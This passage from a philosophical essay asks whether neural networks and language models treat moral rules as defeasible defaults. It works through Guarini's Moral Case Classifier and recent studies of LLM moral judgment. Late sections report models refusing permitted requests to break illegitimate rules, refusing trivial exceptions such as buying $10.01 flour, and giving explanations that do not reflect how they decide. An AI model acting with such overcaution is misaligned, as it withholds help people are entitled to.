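*A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach further. How well it scales is less clear. *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (2023) shows that, when activities take finitely many values, determining what follows from such a set of defaults is complete for the complexity class P^NP[log], so no known method solves every case quickly. It also provides new encodings that can handle larger search spaces.

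A description can also fail by wrongly predicting what happens when we intervene on a unit. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, calculate how strongly each neuron counts as a reason for various propositions, such as that an image shows the digit 2. When they intervene on neurons, the output changes as their calculation predicts. This supports the strongest claim about encoding, that internal states cause the behaviour. But it concerns reasons in general, so to identify a default we would also need to show that a neuron stops counting as a reason for a proposition when a defeater is present.

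### When most birds are penguins

So far we have chosen the weights of the bird network ourselves. Could training produce them if most of the birds in the training data didn't fly?

Suppose the network learns about birds in Antarctica from 90 penguins, which don't fly, and 10 petrels, which do. We start both weights at zero and update them with a simple rule that is older than back-propagation. If "flies" is off when it should be on, we add 1 to the weight of every input that is on. If "flies" is on when it should be off, we subtract 1 from each of those weights. If the answer is correct, we change nothing.

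| Case shown | Sum | Answer | New weight of "bird" | New weight of "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Petrel | 0 | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Penguin | 1 | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Petrel | 0 | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Penguin | 0 | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Petrel | 1 | Correct | 1 | −1 |

After three corrections, the network makes no more mistakes. It would need the same three corrections if there were 9,000 penguins, because a correct answer doesn't change the weights. If we now show it a bird of a new species, with "penguin" off, "flies" turns on, even though 90% of the birds in training could not fly. (Back-propagation usually makes small changes after correct answers as well, so frequencies have more influence, but it can arrive at weights with the same signs.)

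The network can therefore learn a default that most of its examples violate. The "penguin" input is off both when we know that the bird isn't a penguin and when we don't know whether it is, so the network treats missing information about a defeater as if there were no defeater. As we saw in Horty's logic, this is how a default differs in use from a strict rule with its exceptions written in.

The example works because the input marks which birds are exceptions. If we remove the "penguin" unit, the network receives the same input for petrels and penguins, and it can do no better than give the majority answer for every bird. A network can learn a minority default only if something in its input distinguishes the exceptions from the normal cases.

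### Plurals and past tenses

In most real data, the exceptions have no such label. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in inflection, the way words change form to mark tense, number and so on. English speakers say "walked" and "talked" but "sang" and "rang", and most people would make the past tense of an invented verb, "blick", "blicked". The ending -ed looks like a default, but it is also by far the most common pattern, so we can't tell from the English past tense whether a network has learned a default or only the most frequent pattern.

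In 1991, Steven Pinker proposed that people form the past tense with two mechanisms. An associative memory handles irregular verbs and others that sound like them, and a rule adds -ed when the memory finds no good match. In *The Dual-Route Model of the English Past Tense: Another Case Where Defaults Don't Help*, Nakisa and Hahn examine whether the rule is useful and conclude that it is not.

The German plural seemed to offer a better test. German nouns form their plurals in several ways, and only a small minority add -s. But speakers often use -s for surnames, abbreviations and recently borrowed words, which don't resemble most German nouns. Some linguists concluded that -s is the default despite being rare, and predicted that a network would extend one of the common endings instead. The Arabic plural raised a similar question, and *Learning the Arabic Plural* (Forrester and Plunkett, 1994)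 argued that networks can learn minority defaults.

An invented example shows how a minority ending could behave like a default. Suppose we can place every noun on a scale from 0 to 100 according to its sound.

- Forty nouns between 20 and 25 take ending A.
- Forty nouns between 60 and 65 take ending B.
- Eight nouns, at 5, 12, 35, 42, 50, 75, 85 and 95, take ending S.

We give each new noun the same ending as its nearest neighbour on the scale. Only 9% of the known nouns take S, but a new noun takes it if it falls between 0 and 16, 30 and 55, or 70 and 100, which together make up 71% of the scale. S looks like the ending for anything unusual, though we never wrote a rule for that. It covers so much of the scale because the few known nouns that take it are spread out, while the other nouns are packed together.

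We can detect the difference by removing some examples. Without the nouns at 75, 85 and 95, a new noun at 90 is closest to the one at 65 and takes ending B. If the system had a rule that unusual nouns take S, the new noun would still take S.

German plurals are a less helpful test than they first seemed, because German may not have a default plural. Zaretsky and Lange concluded in a 2016 study that it still has none for invented nouns. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020), which cites that study, compared German speakers with encoder-decoder networks, which read a word one letter at a time and then produce its inflected form the same way. The speakers gave widely varying plurals to invented nouns. The networks extended the ending that speakers used most, but they did not reproduce this variety or speakers' use of rarer endings for unusual-sounding words. This counts against these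 networks as models of German speakers, but it doesn't establish that they missed a default.

### Rule or analogy?

Language models learn from far more text than those networks did, so they might have learned rules where the smaller networks relied on similarity. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tests this with English nouns formed from adjectives. Adjectives ending in -able usually take -ity, as in "availability", and those ending in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Others, such as those ending in -ous, vary. "Curious" becomes "curiosity", but "serious" becomes "seriousness".

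The study used GPT-J, an openly available language model from 2021. Its training text is public, so the researchers could fit two simpler models to the same text, one that learns rules and one that relies on similarity to stored words. They then gave invented adjectives to all three models and compared the nouns each preferred.

The two simpler models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular adjectives, but the analogical model did much better for adjectives that vary. Even for the regular adjectives, GPT-J's preferences depended on how often particular words appeared in the training text, which we would expect if it generalises from stored examples but not if it applies a rule. The study concludes that analogy matters more to how language models generalise than researchers had thought.

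This is good evidence about GPT-J and these endings. It doesn't show that current models, which are far more capable, work the same way, or that any model judges lies the way it forms nouns. But the regular adjectives are a reason to be careful about ordinary moral cases. A network could condemn Ann's lie about the car because it holds a default against lying, or only because it has seen many similar lies that people called wrong, and its verdict would be the same either way.

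Unusual cases are more revealing, but even an unusual case can resemble something in the training data, especially when the data include much of the internet. Removing examples and retraining the network is a better test where it is feasible. Suppose we remove the ordinary wrongful lies and keep the innocent bluffs made in games. A system that works purely by analogy will still classify new bluffs as innocent because they resemble the old ones. In a system like Leitgeb's inhibition net, the fact that a bluff is part of a game matters only because it blocks the connection between lying and wrongness. Without that connection, information about the game would make no difference to the verdict.

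## What did a small network trained on moral cases learn?

Particularists need to explain how anyone learns to use moral words. A child hears adults call a few acts wrong and soon applies the word to acts nobody has discussed with her, mostly as the adults would. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that she couldn't do this if wrong acts had nothing in common apart from being wrong. A limited number of examples can teach her the word only if they share a pattern that continues in new cases. If there is such a pattern, some principle describes it, even if that principle is long and complicated.

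*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), a reissue of an essay from 2000, gives an example of how our moral verdicts change as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we hear that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first verdict. People who learn the same facts tend to change their minds at the same points, which would be surprising if there were no pattern to follow. The pattern needn't make each feature count the same way in every case, so a holist can accept the argument, but a particularist who thinks moral thought doesn't depend on principles has to answer it.

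Dancy's answer, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), came out a year before the essay it answers. He argues that the similarities between the examples may be ones that a particularist can accept too, and he suggests neural networks as a possible model of learning without moral principles. A network follows rules, such as the formula for each unit's activity, but these rules aren't about morality. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* also defends particularism against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Tsu finds that they give no compelling argument against the thesis that right acts are "shapeless", meaning that they share no pattern we could describe without moral words. But Dancy has since denied that his particularism depends on this thesis.

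Churchland thought a network could learn prototypes instead of rules. *Rules* suggests that the brain stores these typical situations, built up from experience, and treats each new situation as a variation on the closest one. If you see Johnny quietly taking a banana from the bag next to Michael at lunchtime, you see a theft at once and expect Michael to be upset. You may be wrong, because Michael might have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. Like a default, a prototype supplies a conclusion that further information can overturn. But Churchland thinks the brain tries theft first because theft is the most probable explanation, whereas Lance and Little's normal case can be rare.

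He also describes a relative who lost all use of language after a stroke but still shared out pastries fairly among the children. This is good evidence that she didn't consult sentences to be fair. It is weaker evidence about how she learned to be fair, because she had grown up with language and presumably with rules.

### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by training networks on moral cases. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an early version with 22 training cases. In one, Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives, which is permissible, and in another he kills her and makes a lot of money, which is not. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (Guarini, 2013) analyses the later network, called the Moral Case Classifier, which had 59 training cases and 267 test cases.

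In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. A case can also include one or more of six motives and eight consequences. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) gives the example "Jill kills Jack to make money", which has the target −1 (impermissible). If she kills him in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and saves many innocent lives, the target is 1 (permissible). Every training case included at least one motive or consequence, but some test cases had none.

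The network receives a case one phrase at a time. Eight input units take in each phrase as a list of numbers and feed 24 hidden units, which feed one output unit. After each phrase, the network copies the hidden units' values to 24 context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next phrase. The context units serve as a short-term memory, so the hidden units' values at the end of a case can depend on everything in it.

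Guarini trained networks in two ways. In "straight" training, the target stays at zero until the case is complete. In "subcase" training, the network also has to classify the part of the case it has received so far. Subcase training was always faster, and it sometimes worked on networks that straight training couldn't train. It also makes the task resemble the broken-promise example, because a later phrase can require a different verdict.

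If every context unit connects to every hidden unit, as is usual in this design, the network has 8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24 = 792 weights. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that these numbers are the pattern, since they determine a verdict on every possible case. Dancy could reply that nobody would call a list of 792 numbers a moral principle. Guarini takes a middle position and looks for short statements about killing, self-defence and so on that describe what the weights do.

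### Killing to escape a burden

Many of his cases imitate a dispute about abortion. In 1971, Judith Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who needs your kidneys to survive. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself, and that ending a pregnancy that results from rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Some people object that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills.

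Guarini trained the network to agree with this objection. He takes no side on abortion himself, but he wants to understand how someone can classify two cases differently and still find them similar. Four training cases and 33 test cases involved killing someone and gaining freedom from an imposed burden, and all of them came out impermissible. The same numbers involved allowing someone to die and gaining this freedom, and all of those came out permissible. (One sentence in his paper implies that the killings came out permissible, but the counts and the rest of the argument require the opposite.)

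He then gave the trained network two unusual cases. The first was "Jill kills Jack", which the network classified as impermissible. For the second, he replaced the verb with numbers that the network had never received in training, giving "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classified this as permissible. He concludes that killing counts towards impermissibility and that freedom from an imposed burden counts towards permissibility.

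Both probes are weaker than they look. "Jill kills Jack" wasn't a training case, but every case in which Jill kills Jack begins with those phrases. If subcase training supplied a target at that point, the network had already learned the answer to the probe. The blank is a set of unfamiliar numbers rather than a true absence, and if those numbers happened to resemble the ones for "allows to die", the network would tend to treat the two alike. Testing several different blanks would have been more convincing.

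A plain sum can also reproduce these verdicts if killing scores −4, allowing someone to die scores 0, each kind of freedom scores 1, and a case is permissible when the total is above zero.

| Case | Network's verdict | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack | Impermissible | −4 |
| Jill _____ Jack, and gains freedom from an imposed burden | Permissible | 1 |
| Jill allows Jack to die, and gains freedom from an imposed burden | Permissible | 1 |
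| Jill kills Jack, and gains freedom from an imposed burden | Impermissible | −3 |
| Jill kills Jack to gain freedom from an imposed burden, and avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy | Impermissible | −1 |

These verdicts are therefore compatible with a very simple form of atomism, in which killing always counts in the same direction and by the same amount. Guarini prefers the weaker claim that the direction is fixed but the amount can vary, because of what he found when he examined the hidden units for a case like the last one in the table.

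### Distances between cases

At the end of a case, the hidden units hold 24 values, which we can treat as a point in a 24-dimensional space. Nobody specified which cases resemble one another, but training arranged the points so that some cases lie closer together than others.

Guarini examined this arrangement using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. He drew each of the 326 cases as a cone whose position, size, direction and colours represented the first 14 components. On the first component, the impermissible cases lie on one side of zero and the permissible ones on the other. In general, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief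 of extreme suffering move it the other way. Among the permissible cases, the fifth component separates those that involve freedom from a burden or saving many innocent lives from the rest, and cases with both features score higher still.

He then measured how far a case lies from the average permissible case and from the average impermissible case. He used Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a group of points is spread. If x is the point, μ is the average of the group and S is its covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary and vary together, then

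distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

In one dimension, this is just the number of standard deviations between the point and the average.

On this measure, the killing he examined lies closer to the permissible cases, although the network classifies it as impermissible. He explains that freedom counts more than killing in the weights leading into the hidden units, but less in the weights leading to the output. Each feature counts in the same direction at both stages, and only the amounts change. He suggests that something similar may happen in a person who condemns abortion after rape but is surprised to feel the force of the violinist example.

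In his main discussion, Guarini describes the case as killing to gain freedom from an imposed burden, but his fuller description adds freedom from nine months in bed and from an invasion of privacy. He says that these features helped to draw the case towards the permissible ones, because many permissible cases previously given to the network had them. So the case involves more than killing and freedom from a burden, and we can infer little from its position about how the network weighs those two features.

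Its position could also have a different cause. Suppose a network has only two hidden units, u and v, and classifies a case as permissible whenever u is above zero. The average u is 3 for permissible cases and −3 for impermissible ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The average v is 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 4 for permissible cases and 1 for impermissible ones. Within each group, u and v vary independently. A new case has u = −0.5 and v = 4.

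| Distance from the new case to | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| The average permissible case | 5.32 | 3.64 |
| The average impermissible case | 4.72 | 4.72 |

The verdict is "impermissible", and the case is closer to the impermissible group in straight-line distance. It is closer to the permissible group in Mahalanobis distance only because that group is more spread out in v. But v has no effect on the verdict, so a feature that raises v doesn't count towards permissibility.

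Guarini accepts that another measure of similarity might give different results, but replies that any sensible measure will depend on the features that make up a case, and that the holist he has in mind can't explain this. That is a reasonable defence of features, but it doesn't show that their positions among the hidden units reflect reasons. To show that, he would have to change the hidden units' values and see whether the verdict changes, which is the strongest of the three tests for whether a network encodes a principle.

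### How much can depend on context?

Guarini considers a holist who treats killing to escape a burden as an indivisible whole, in which killing and freedom from the burden don't contribute separately. He calls this view "ultra holism" and places it at one end of a range of views, ordered by how much a feature's contribution depends on other features.

| View | What killing contributes |
|---|---|
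| Atomism | The same amount in the same direction in every case |
| Weak contributory standard | A fixed direction, subject to a manageable list of enablers and defeaters, but a varying amount |
| Moderate holism | A default direction, which the context can cancel or reverse |
| Extreme holism | A direction in each context, but no default |
| Ultra holism | Nothing separate from the whole case |

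How much a killing counts against an act can vary, because other facts can strengthen or weaken that reason. If bank robbers plan in detail how to kill the tellers, the planning may make the killing worse. But if a country under attack plans how to kill invading soldiers within the laws of war, the planning may make the killing less bad, because it keeps the violence from escalating. The killing still counts against the act in both cases.

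His objection to ultra holism, which treats every case as an indivisible whole, is that it leaves no room for degrees of similarity. If the parts of a case don't matter, three cases might as well all be equally far apart, and a system that learned them would have no basis for classifying a fourth. The cases also aren't arranged this way in the network's hidden units, where adding killing to a case tends to move it in one direction and adding freedom from a burden tends to move it in the other. This seems a good argument against ultra holism, but particularists don't have to hold so strong a view.

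Extreme holists allow features to contribute separately, so they can say that some cases are more alike than others, but Guarini thinks they still can't explain learning. Suppose a system has learned verdicts on a killing done for revenge and on a letting-die that saves many lives, and is then given a killing that saves many lives. If it applies what it learned about killing and about saving lives, it gives each a default direction, as moderate holism says. Otherwise, it has to store every verdict separately and can't classify the new case.

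Jackson, Pettit and Smith were right that generalizing requires a pattern, but the pattern needn't give each feature a default direction. A driver should keep left in Britain and right in France, so neither keeping left nor being in Britain has a default direction. Yet a network with a few hidden units can learn the combination from examples and apply it to drivers and roads that weren't in its training. An atomist can reply that the real reason is keeping to the side that other drivers use, which always counts the same way. But a network given only the side and the country has to construct that feature from them.

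Particularists have a further difficulty in using networks as their model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Selim Berker that particularists are committed to denying that any finite formula combines reasons into verdicts. Berker thinks this makes it hard to understand what they mean by saying that a fact "counts in favour" of an act. A trained network's weights and activation rules are a finite formula for combining its inputs, so the network avoids this problem but can't be an example of reasons combining without such a formula.

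### Three ways out of a cave

Dancy is a moderate holist, so he can say that default directions carry over from one case to the next. Guarini objects instead to Dancy's test for finding them. Under that test, a reason needs explaining only when it *doesn't* count in its default direction. Guarini gives three versions of a familiar example, in which a large man is stuck in the only entrance to a cave with many people behind him.

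In one version, the trapped people can save themselves only by killing the stuck man, and they do. In another, they get out by wounding him gravely, and he survives. In the last, they ask him to make a little effort, and he frees himself unharmed. Guarini thinks the killing is morally more similar to the wounding than to the request. Someone could try to justify the killing by comparing it with the wounding, but it would be perverse to argue that the people may kill the man because they may ask him to move. A plausible explanation is that there are reasons against killing and wounding, which saving everyone outweighs, but no reason against asking. If saving everyone removed those reasons instead of outweighing them, the three cases should seem much more alike.

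This supports the view that killing still counts when it is justified. It is a weaker objection to Dancy's test. Guarini says colleagues often press him to explain why killing still counts in the first version, so even a reason that counts in its default direction can need explaining. But Dancy can distinguish what a reason needs in order to count from what a doubtful colleague needs to hear to believe that it counts.

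We can use the same method to look for undercutting. Carla's bluff seems morally closer to a footballer's feint than to Ann's lie about the car, which is what we would expect if nothing counts against the bluff. But these comparisons rely on our own judgement. The network's only verbs were "kills" and "allows to die", so it couldn't have distinguished the wounding from the request.

### Ross's duties or Lance and Little's defaults?

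If Guarini is right about the network, killing counts against an act in every case, and the exceptions are cases in which something outweighs it. This fits Ross's view better than that of Lance and Little, who think a feature can stop counting altogether. Guarini's general account of contributory standards allows for defeaters, but he doesn't identify any in the network. He says he hasn't analysed it enough to know whether some features even strengthen or weaken others.

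Self-defence would be the obvious case to test, because one might think that an attacker has lost his claim not to be killed. If self-defence undercuts the reason against killing, it should make no difference to the network whether Jill, in defending herself, kills Jack or allows him to die. If self-defence only outweighs that reason, the killing should still lie nearer to the impermissible end. Guarini says that killing reliably moves a case in that direction compared with similar cases without killing. This suggests outweighing, but he describes a general tendency and doesn't report this comparison.

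The inputs also already contained much of the moral interpretation. Someone who hears about Thomson's violinist has to recognise that he is a burden that other people imposed on you. The network received "freedom from imposed burden" as a ready-made phrase, along with "self-defence" and "revenge", and only had to learn how these phrases affect the verdict. Guarini admits this limitation and notes that the network would miss what "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewy" have in common. The two sentences share no words, but we can see that both acts violate someone's autonomy. He suggests that another system could detect such violations and pass them on to the network. The network would then have to train on the new label, which takes time, whereas people who learn a new concept often see old cases differently almost at once.

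Guarini says that the network, with 57 units, is almost certainly not a realistic model of the brain. But it does show that a system can learn to sort new combinations of familiar moral features without anyone programming in a moral rule. That supports part of what Dancy said, though Guarini can still describe the result with contributory standards. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he treats such standards as attempts to state the ways in which cases are alike, and he doubts that Dancy's particularism can explain how cases can be more or less alike.

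Guarini didn't test the network for most of the marks of a default, so it remains unclear whether it had acquired one. He made sure that freedom from a burden occurred equally often in permissible and impermissible cases, so a difference in frequency can't explain the position of the killing he examined. But he didn't vary how often killing was wrong. To test whether the verdict on "Jill kills Jack" merely follows the majority of training cases, he could have trained another network mostly on killings in self-defence, with targets only for complete cases, and then presented "Jill kills Jack" again without further details.

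He also did not test whether the exceptions depend on the normal case, which he could have done by retraining the network without the ordinary wrongful killings. He did not test the network on unfamiliar kinds of exceptions either. Its 267 test cases rearranged the people, acts, motives and consequences from the training cases, so they tested whether it could handle new combinations. The network has no input, for example, to indicate that Jack stabs Jill as part of a play.

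## Do language models treat moral rules as defaults with exceptions?

Guarini's network could process only cases built from two verbs and a short list of motives. Language models accept cases described in ordinary words, so researchers can test almost any exception to a moral rule. These tests have shown that context changes the verdicts of nearly every model. It is much less clear that the models encode moral rules as defaults, because a verdict can change with context for other reasons.

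### Hostages and families

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 large language models (LLMs) on 302 dilemmas. In each one, the model chooses between two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". For example, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

Sauter and Schirmer had another model write up to three variations of each dilemma, all with the same two actions as the original. The first spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes by the gang. The second adds emotional detail, such as the hostages' terrified screams. The third replaces strangers with people close to you, so the gang is holding your family.

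Each model answered each case 60 times, with three wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models typically kept the rule. With the added context, nearly all of them became more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones.

We would expect this if the models treated rules as considerations that others can outweigh. But the rule against killing applies in every hostage variation, because shooting the gang's leader is a killing whoever the hostages are. So the study could find cases where the rule is outweighed, but it was not designed to find cases where it is undercut. Sauter and Schirmer also varied one factor at a time, so their results don't show how factors combine.

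Another difficulty is that all the added context favours breaking the rule, and there is no comparison with irrelevant changes. A model that became less careful whenever a story was longer or more upsetting would give similar results. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the versions about families and friends are hardly longer than the originals. The effect of upsetting content is harder to rule out. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put unrelated passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before dilemmas from the same collection. Unpleasant passages made a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30% less likely on average to choose the moral action, even in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The larger GPT-4.1 was steadier, and its results on the hard dilemmas did not differ significantly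 from its baseline when these passages were added. So the emotional variations may work partly by changing the tone of the text, at least in small models.

### A two-by-two test

To tell outweighing from undercutting, we have to vary the lie as well as the context. Suppose we ask a model how wrong various acts are, on a scale where higher numbers mean more wrong and negative numbers mean praiseworthy. These ratings are invented:

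| Context | With a lie | Without a lie | Effect of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| A bluffing game | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| A life is saved | 25 | −35 | 60 |

In the last row, Ben could save his friend either by lying to the killer or by bolting the door. Each test uses the ordinary row and one other, so it has two rows and two columns.

The rating of the lie falls in both contexts, to 12 in the game and to 25 in the rescue, but the effect of lying, shown in the last column, differs. In the game, lying makes almost no difference, so the game has undercut the reason against it. In the rescue, lying makes an act worse by 60 points, as it ordinarily does. Saving the life improves both acts by 45 points without weakening the reason against lying, so it outweighs that reason. In a reversal, the effect of lying would be negative.

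The scale has to go below zero for this to work. If it stopped at "not wrong at all", saving the friend without a lie would score 0 instead of −35. The effect of lying would appear to be 25 instead of 60, and outweighing would look like partial undercutting.

The result for outweighing also assumes that equal differences in rating reflect equal differences in a model's moral judgment. We don't know whether this holds for a step from −35 to 25 and a step from 10 to 70, even though both are 60 points. The result for undercutting depends less on the scale. If a model represents a bluff as exactly as innocent as an honest move, the two will get the same rating however we stretch the scale, but we should check that both ratings aren't simply at one end of it.

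A search found no published study that gives language models this test. The closest is *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025), which varied whether an act breaks the wording of a rule and whether it defeats the rule's purpose. In one of its cases, a restaurant forbids dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers.

| What the customer brings | Against the wording? | Against the purpose? |
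|---|---|---|
| A noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A friend | No | No |

The models rated how strongly they agreed that the customer "broke the rule". The rule's wording and purpose both affected the answers of all eight models in the two main experiments. In the second experiment, which used newer models, the effect of wording nearly always depended on purpose, and vice versa.

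This has the right structure but addresses a different question, because someone who brings a service dog may break the rule without doing anything wrong. If the models had rated how wrong it was, and had rated the service dog no worse than the friend, we would have good evidence of undercutting. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tests for interactions, in models that can process images. It varies whether someone uses personal force, intends harm and benefits from it, but we would not expect any of these conditions to stop harm from counting against an action.

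### When a rule doesn't deserve obedience

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) come closer to comparing the two kinds of exception, although that was not their aim. They tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 invented requests for help breaking a rule. In some requests, the rule comes from a body with no right to impose it. There is arguably no reason to obey such a rule, which makes these cases of undercutting. In others, the rule is valid but the user has a compelling reason to break it, such as an emergency, which looks like outweighing.

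| The rule | Requests the models helped with |
|---|---|
| Just and properly applied | 4.2% |
| Valid, but there is a compelling reason to break it | 22.7% |
| Imposed without authority | 32.9% |

The models distinguish between good and bad reasons for breaking a rule, and they help somewhat more when the user has no obligation to follow it. The gap between 22.7% and 32.9% is only weak evidence that a rule's authority matters, because the two groups contain different rules and different users. A proper test would keep the rule the same and change only its authority.

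Across all the rules that didn't deserve obedience, the models refused 75.4% of requests. These refusals don't show that the models judged the rule-breaking to be wrong, because developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, and more than half of these requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself. But the models also refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such information. They often discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and then refused anyway. Pattison and colleagues reported such a discussion in 57.5% of responses, though this figure is probably too high, since their human reviewers found that the automated judge detected too many.

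DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, found similar rigidity about everyday instructions. In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people they asked, 92.3% would buy it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta hardly ever made exceptions of this kind. Across ten scenarios, each with six degrees of departure from the instruction, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations, and less often than Google's, the most flexible, in 48. When told to reason as a consequentialist, GPT-4o still wouldn't buy the flour, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the extra cent.

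This is compatible with the finding that context affects nearly every model's behaviour. A model that breaks a rule in 10% of trials, and in 20% when the context favours breaking it, is sensitive to context but still usually keeps the rule. The instruction about flour is also not a moral rule. A model that won't spend an extra cent against instructions may follow instructions in general, which would tell us little about how it treats lying.

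### "Cats are cute" and "all cats are cute"

To hold a default, a system has to keep a generalization after meeting an exception to it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 28 models and 20 patterns of reasoning. In one pattern, heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are both heavy, and A is not on the table. We should still presume that B is on the table, since A's being an exception is not evidence about B. The models agreed 59% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, though most of the newer and larger ones did well. The models were better at withdrawing a conclusion. When told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, they were right 87% of the time in declining to infer that Tweety flies. Over the 15 least controversial patterns, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 96.5%.

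The models did much worse when asked whether a conclusion follows *deductively*. "Chuck is cute" doesn't follow deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", because Chuck might be an exception. About three-quarters of the time, the models wrongly said that conclusions like this do follow deductively. Models that were better at drawing default conclusions tended to be worse at recognizing that those conclusions don't follow deductively. The models may have read "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", or just been inclined to say yes.

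Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy, by an average of 11 points among those that had scored above 75%. One common mistake was to treat an exception as refuting the generalization. Lerner and Leslie found people making a related mistake about lions' manes, so the models may still have defaults despite making it. But it means we shouldn't rely on a model's own account of whether its rule has exceptions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

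### Earlier studies

The question goes back at least to *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of cases in which someone might reasonably break a rule, for instance by cutting in line. The paper asked models whether breaking the rule was OK in each case. It also used a prompt that took the model through smaller questions first, which was meant to bring its answers closer to people's. According to DiSorbo and colleagues, the models of that time were close to chance at predicting when people would allow an exception, and often kept giving the same answer. By contrast, in the second experiment by Nunes and colleagues, the median correlation between models' and people's ratings was about 0.9. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress.

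Later studies controlled the context more closely. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) generated dilemmas from simple causal diagrams and found that the factors it varied affected the judgements of both people and models. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) compared the same action in different settings, such as stealing food to survive and stealing luxuries, and used human judgements to learn which features of the setting matter. Such comparisons can show that hunger makes a theft less bad, but not whether hunger outweighs the reason against stealing or removes it. To determine that, we would also need to know how people judge a hungry person who doesn't steal.

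Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked instead whether models have stable moral preferences. He gave 39 models five general questions, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model answered them 161 times, choosing from a different limited set of answers each time. A model was consistent if the preferences it showed in one round didn't contradict those it showed in others. Seven models passed at the 5% level, meaning that they were more consistent than at least 95% of simulated models that chose at random. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed, so some models probably have fairly stable preferences. But a model's preferences could be stable whether it followed exceptionless rules, Ross's duties or defaults. The later studies are more useful here because they vary the case.

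### The wording of a case and the reasons given for a verdict

Written test cases identify some of the morally relevant features for the model. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that verbs such as "steal" and "lie" signal what is at stake, and that written cases omit most of the irrelevant detail of a real decision. If we write that Carla "lies about her card", a model may react to the word "lies", but if we write that she "bluffs", the word already implies the excuse. The two-by-two test should therefore also include a version in which she "announces a card she does not hold". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar worry about the word "morally".

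Some models also seem to contradict themselves when a question is framed differently. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three fairly small models to judge a scenario from the standpoint of a single ethical theory, framing the question in three ways. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs they compared. This is a serious problem for inferring a principle from a single answer. But the framings raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the changes may have been reasonable. The translation could also create contradictions. For example, "one ought to tell the truth" conflicts with "one may lie to a killer" if "ought" is read as "always ought", but not if the first statement is a default.

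The results on rules are more robust. Nunes and colleagues reworded the instructions and reversed the rating scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree". The ratings changed somewhat, but a rule's wording and purpose still clearly affected them in every model.

A model's explanations are a poor guide to what produced its verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma about whom a self-driving car should save. When the models reasoned before deciding, they appealed mainly to duties and fairness. When they decided first and explained afterwards, they appealed more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. At least one of these sets of reasons probably doesn't fully explain how the models decide.

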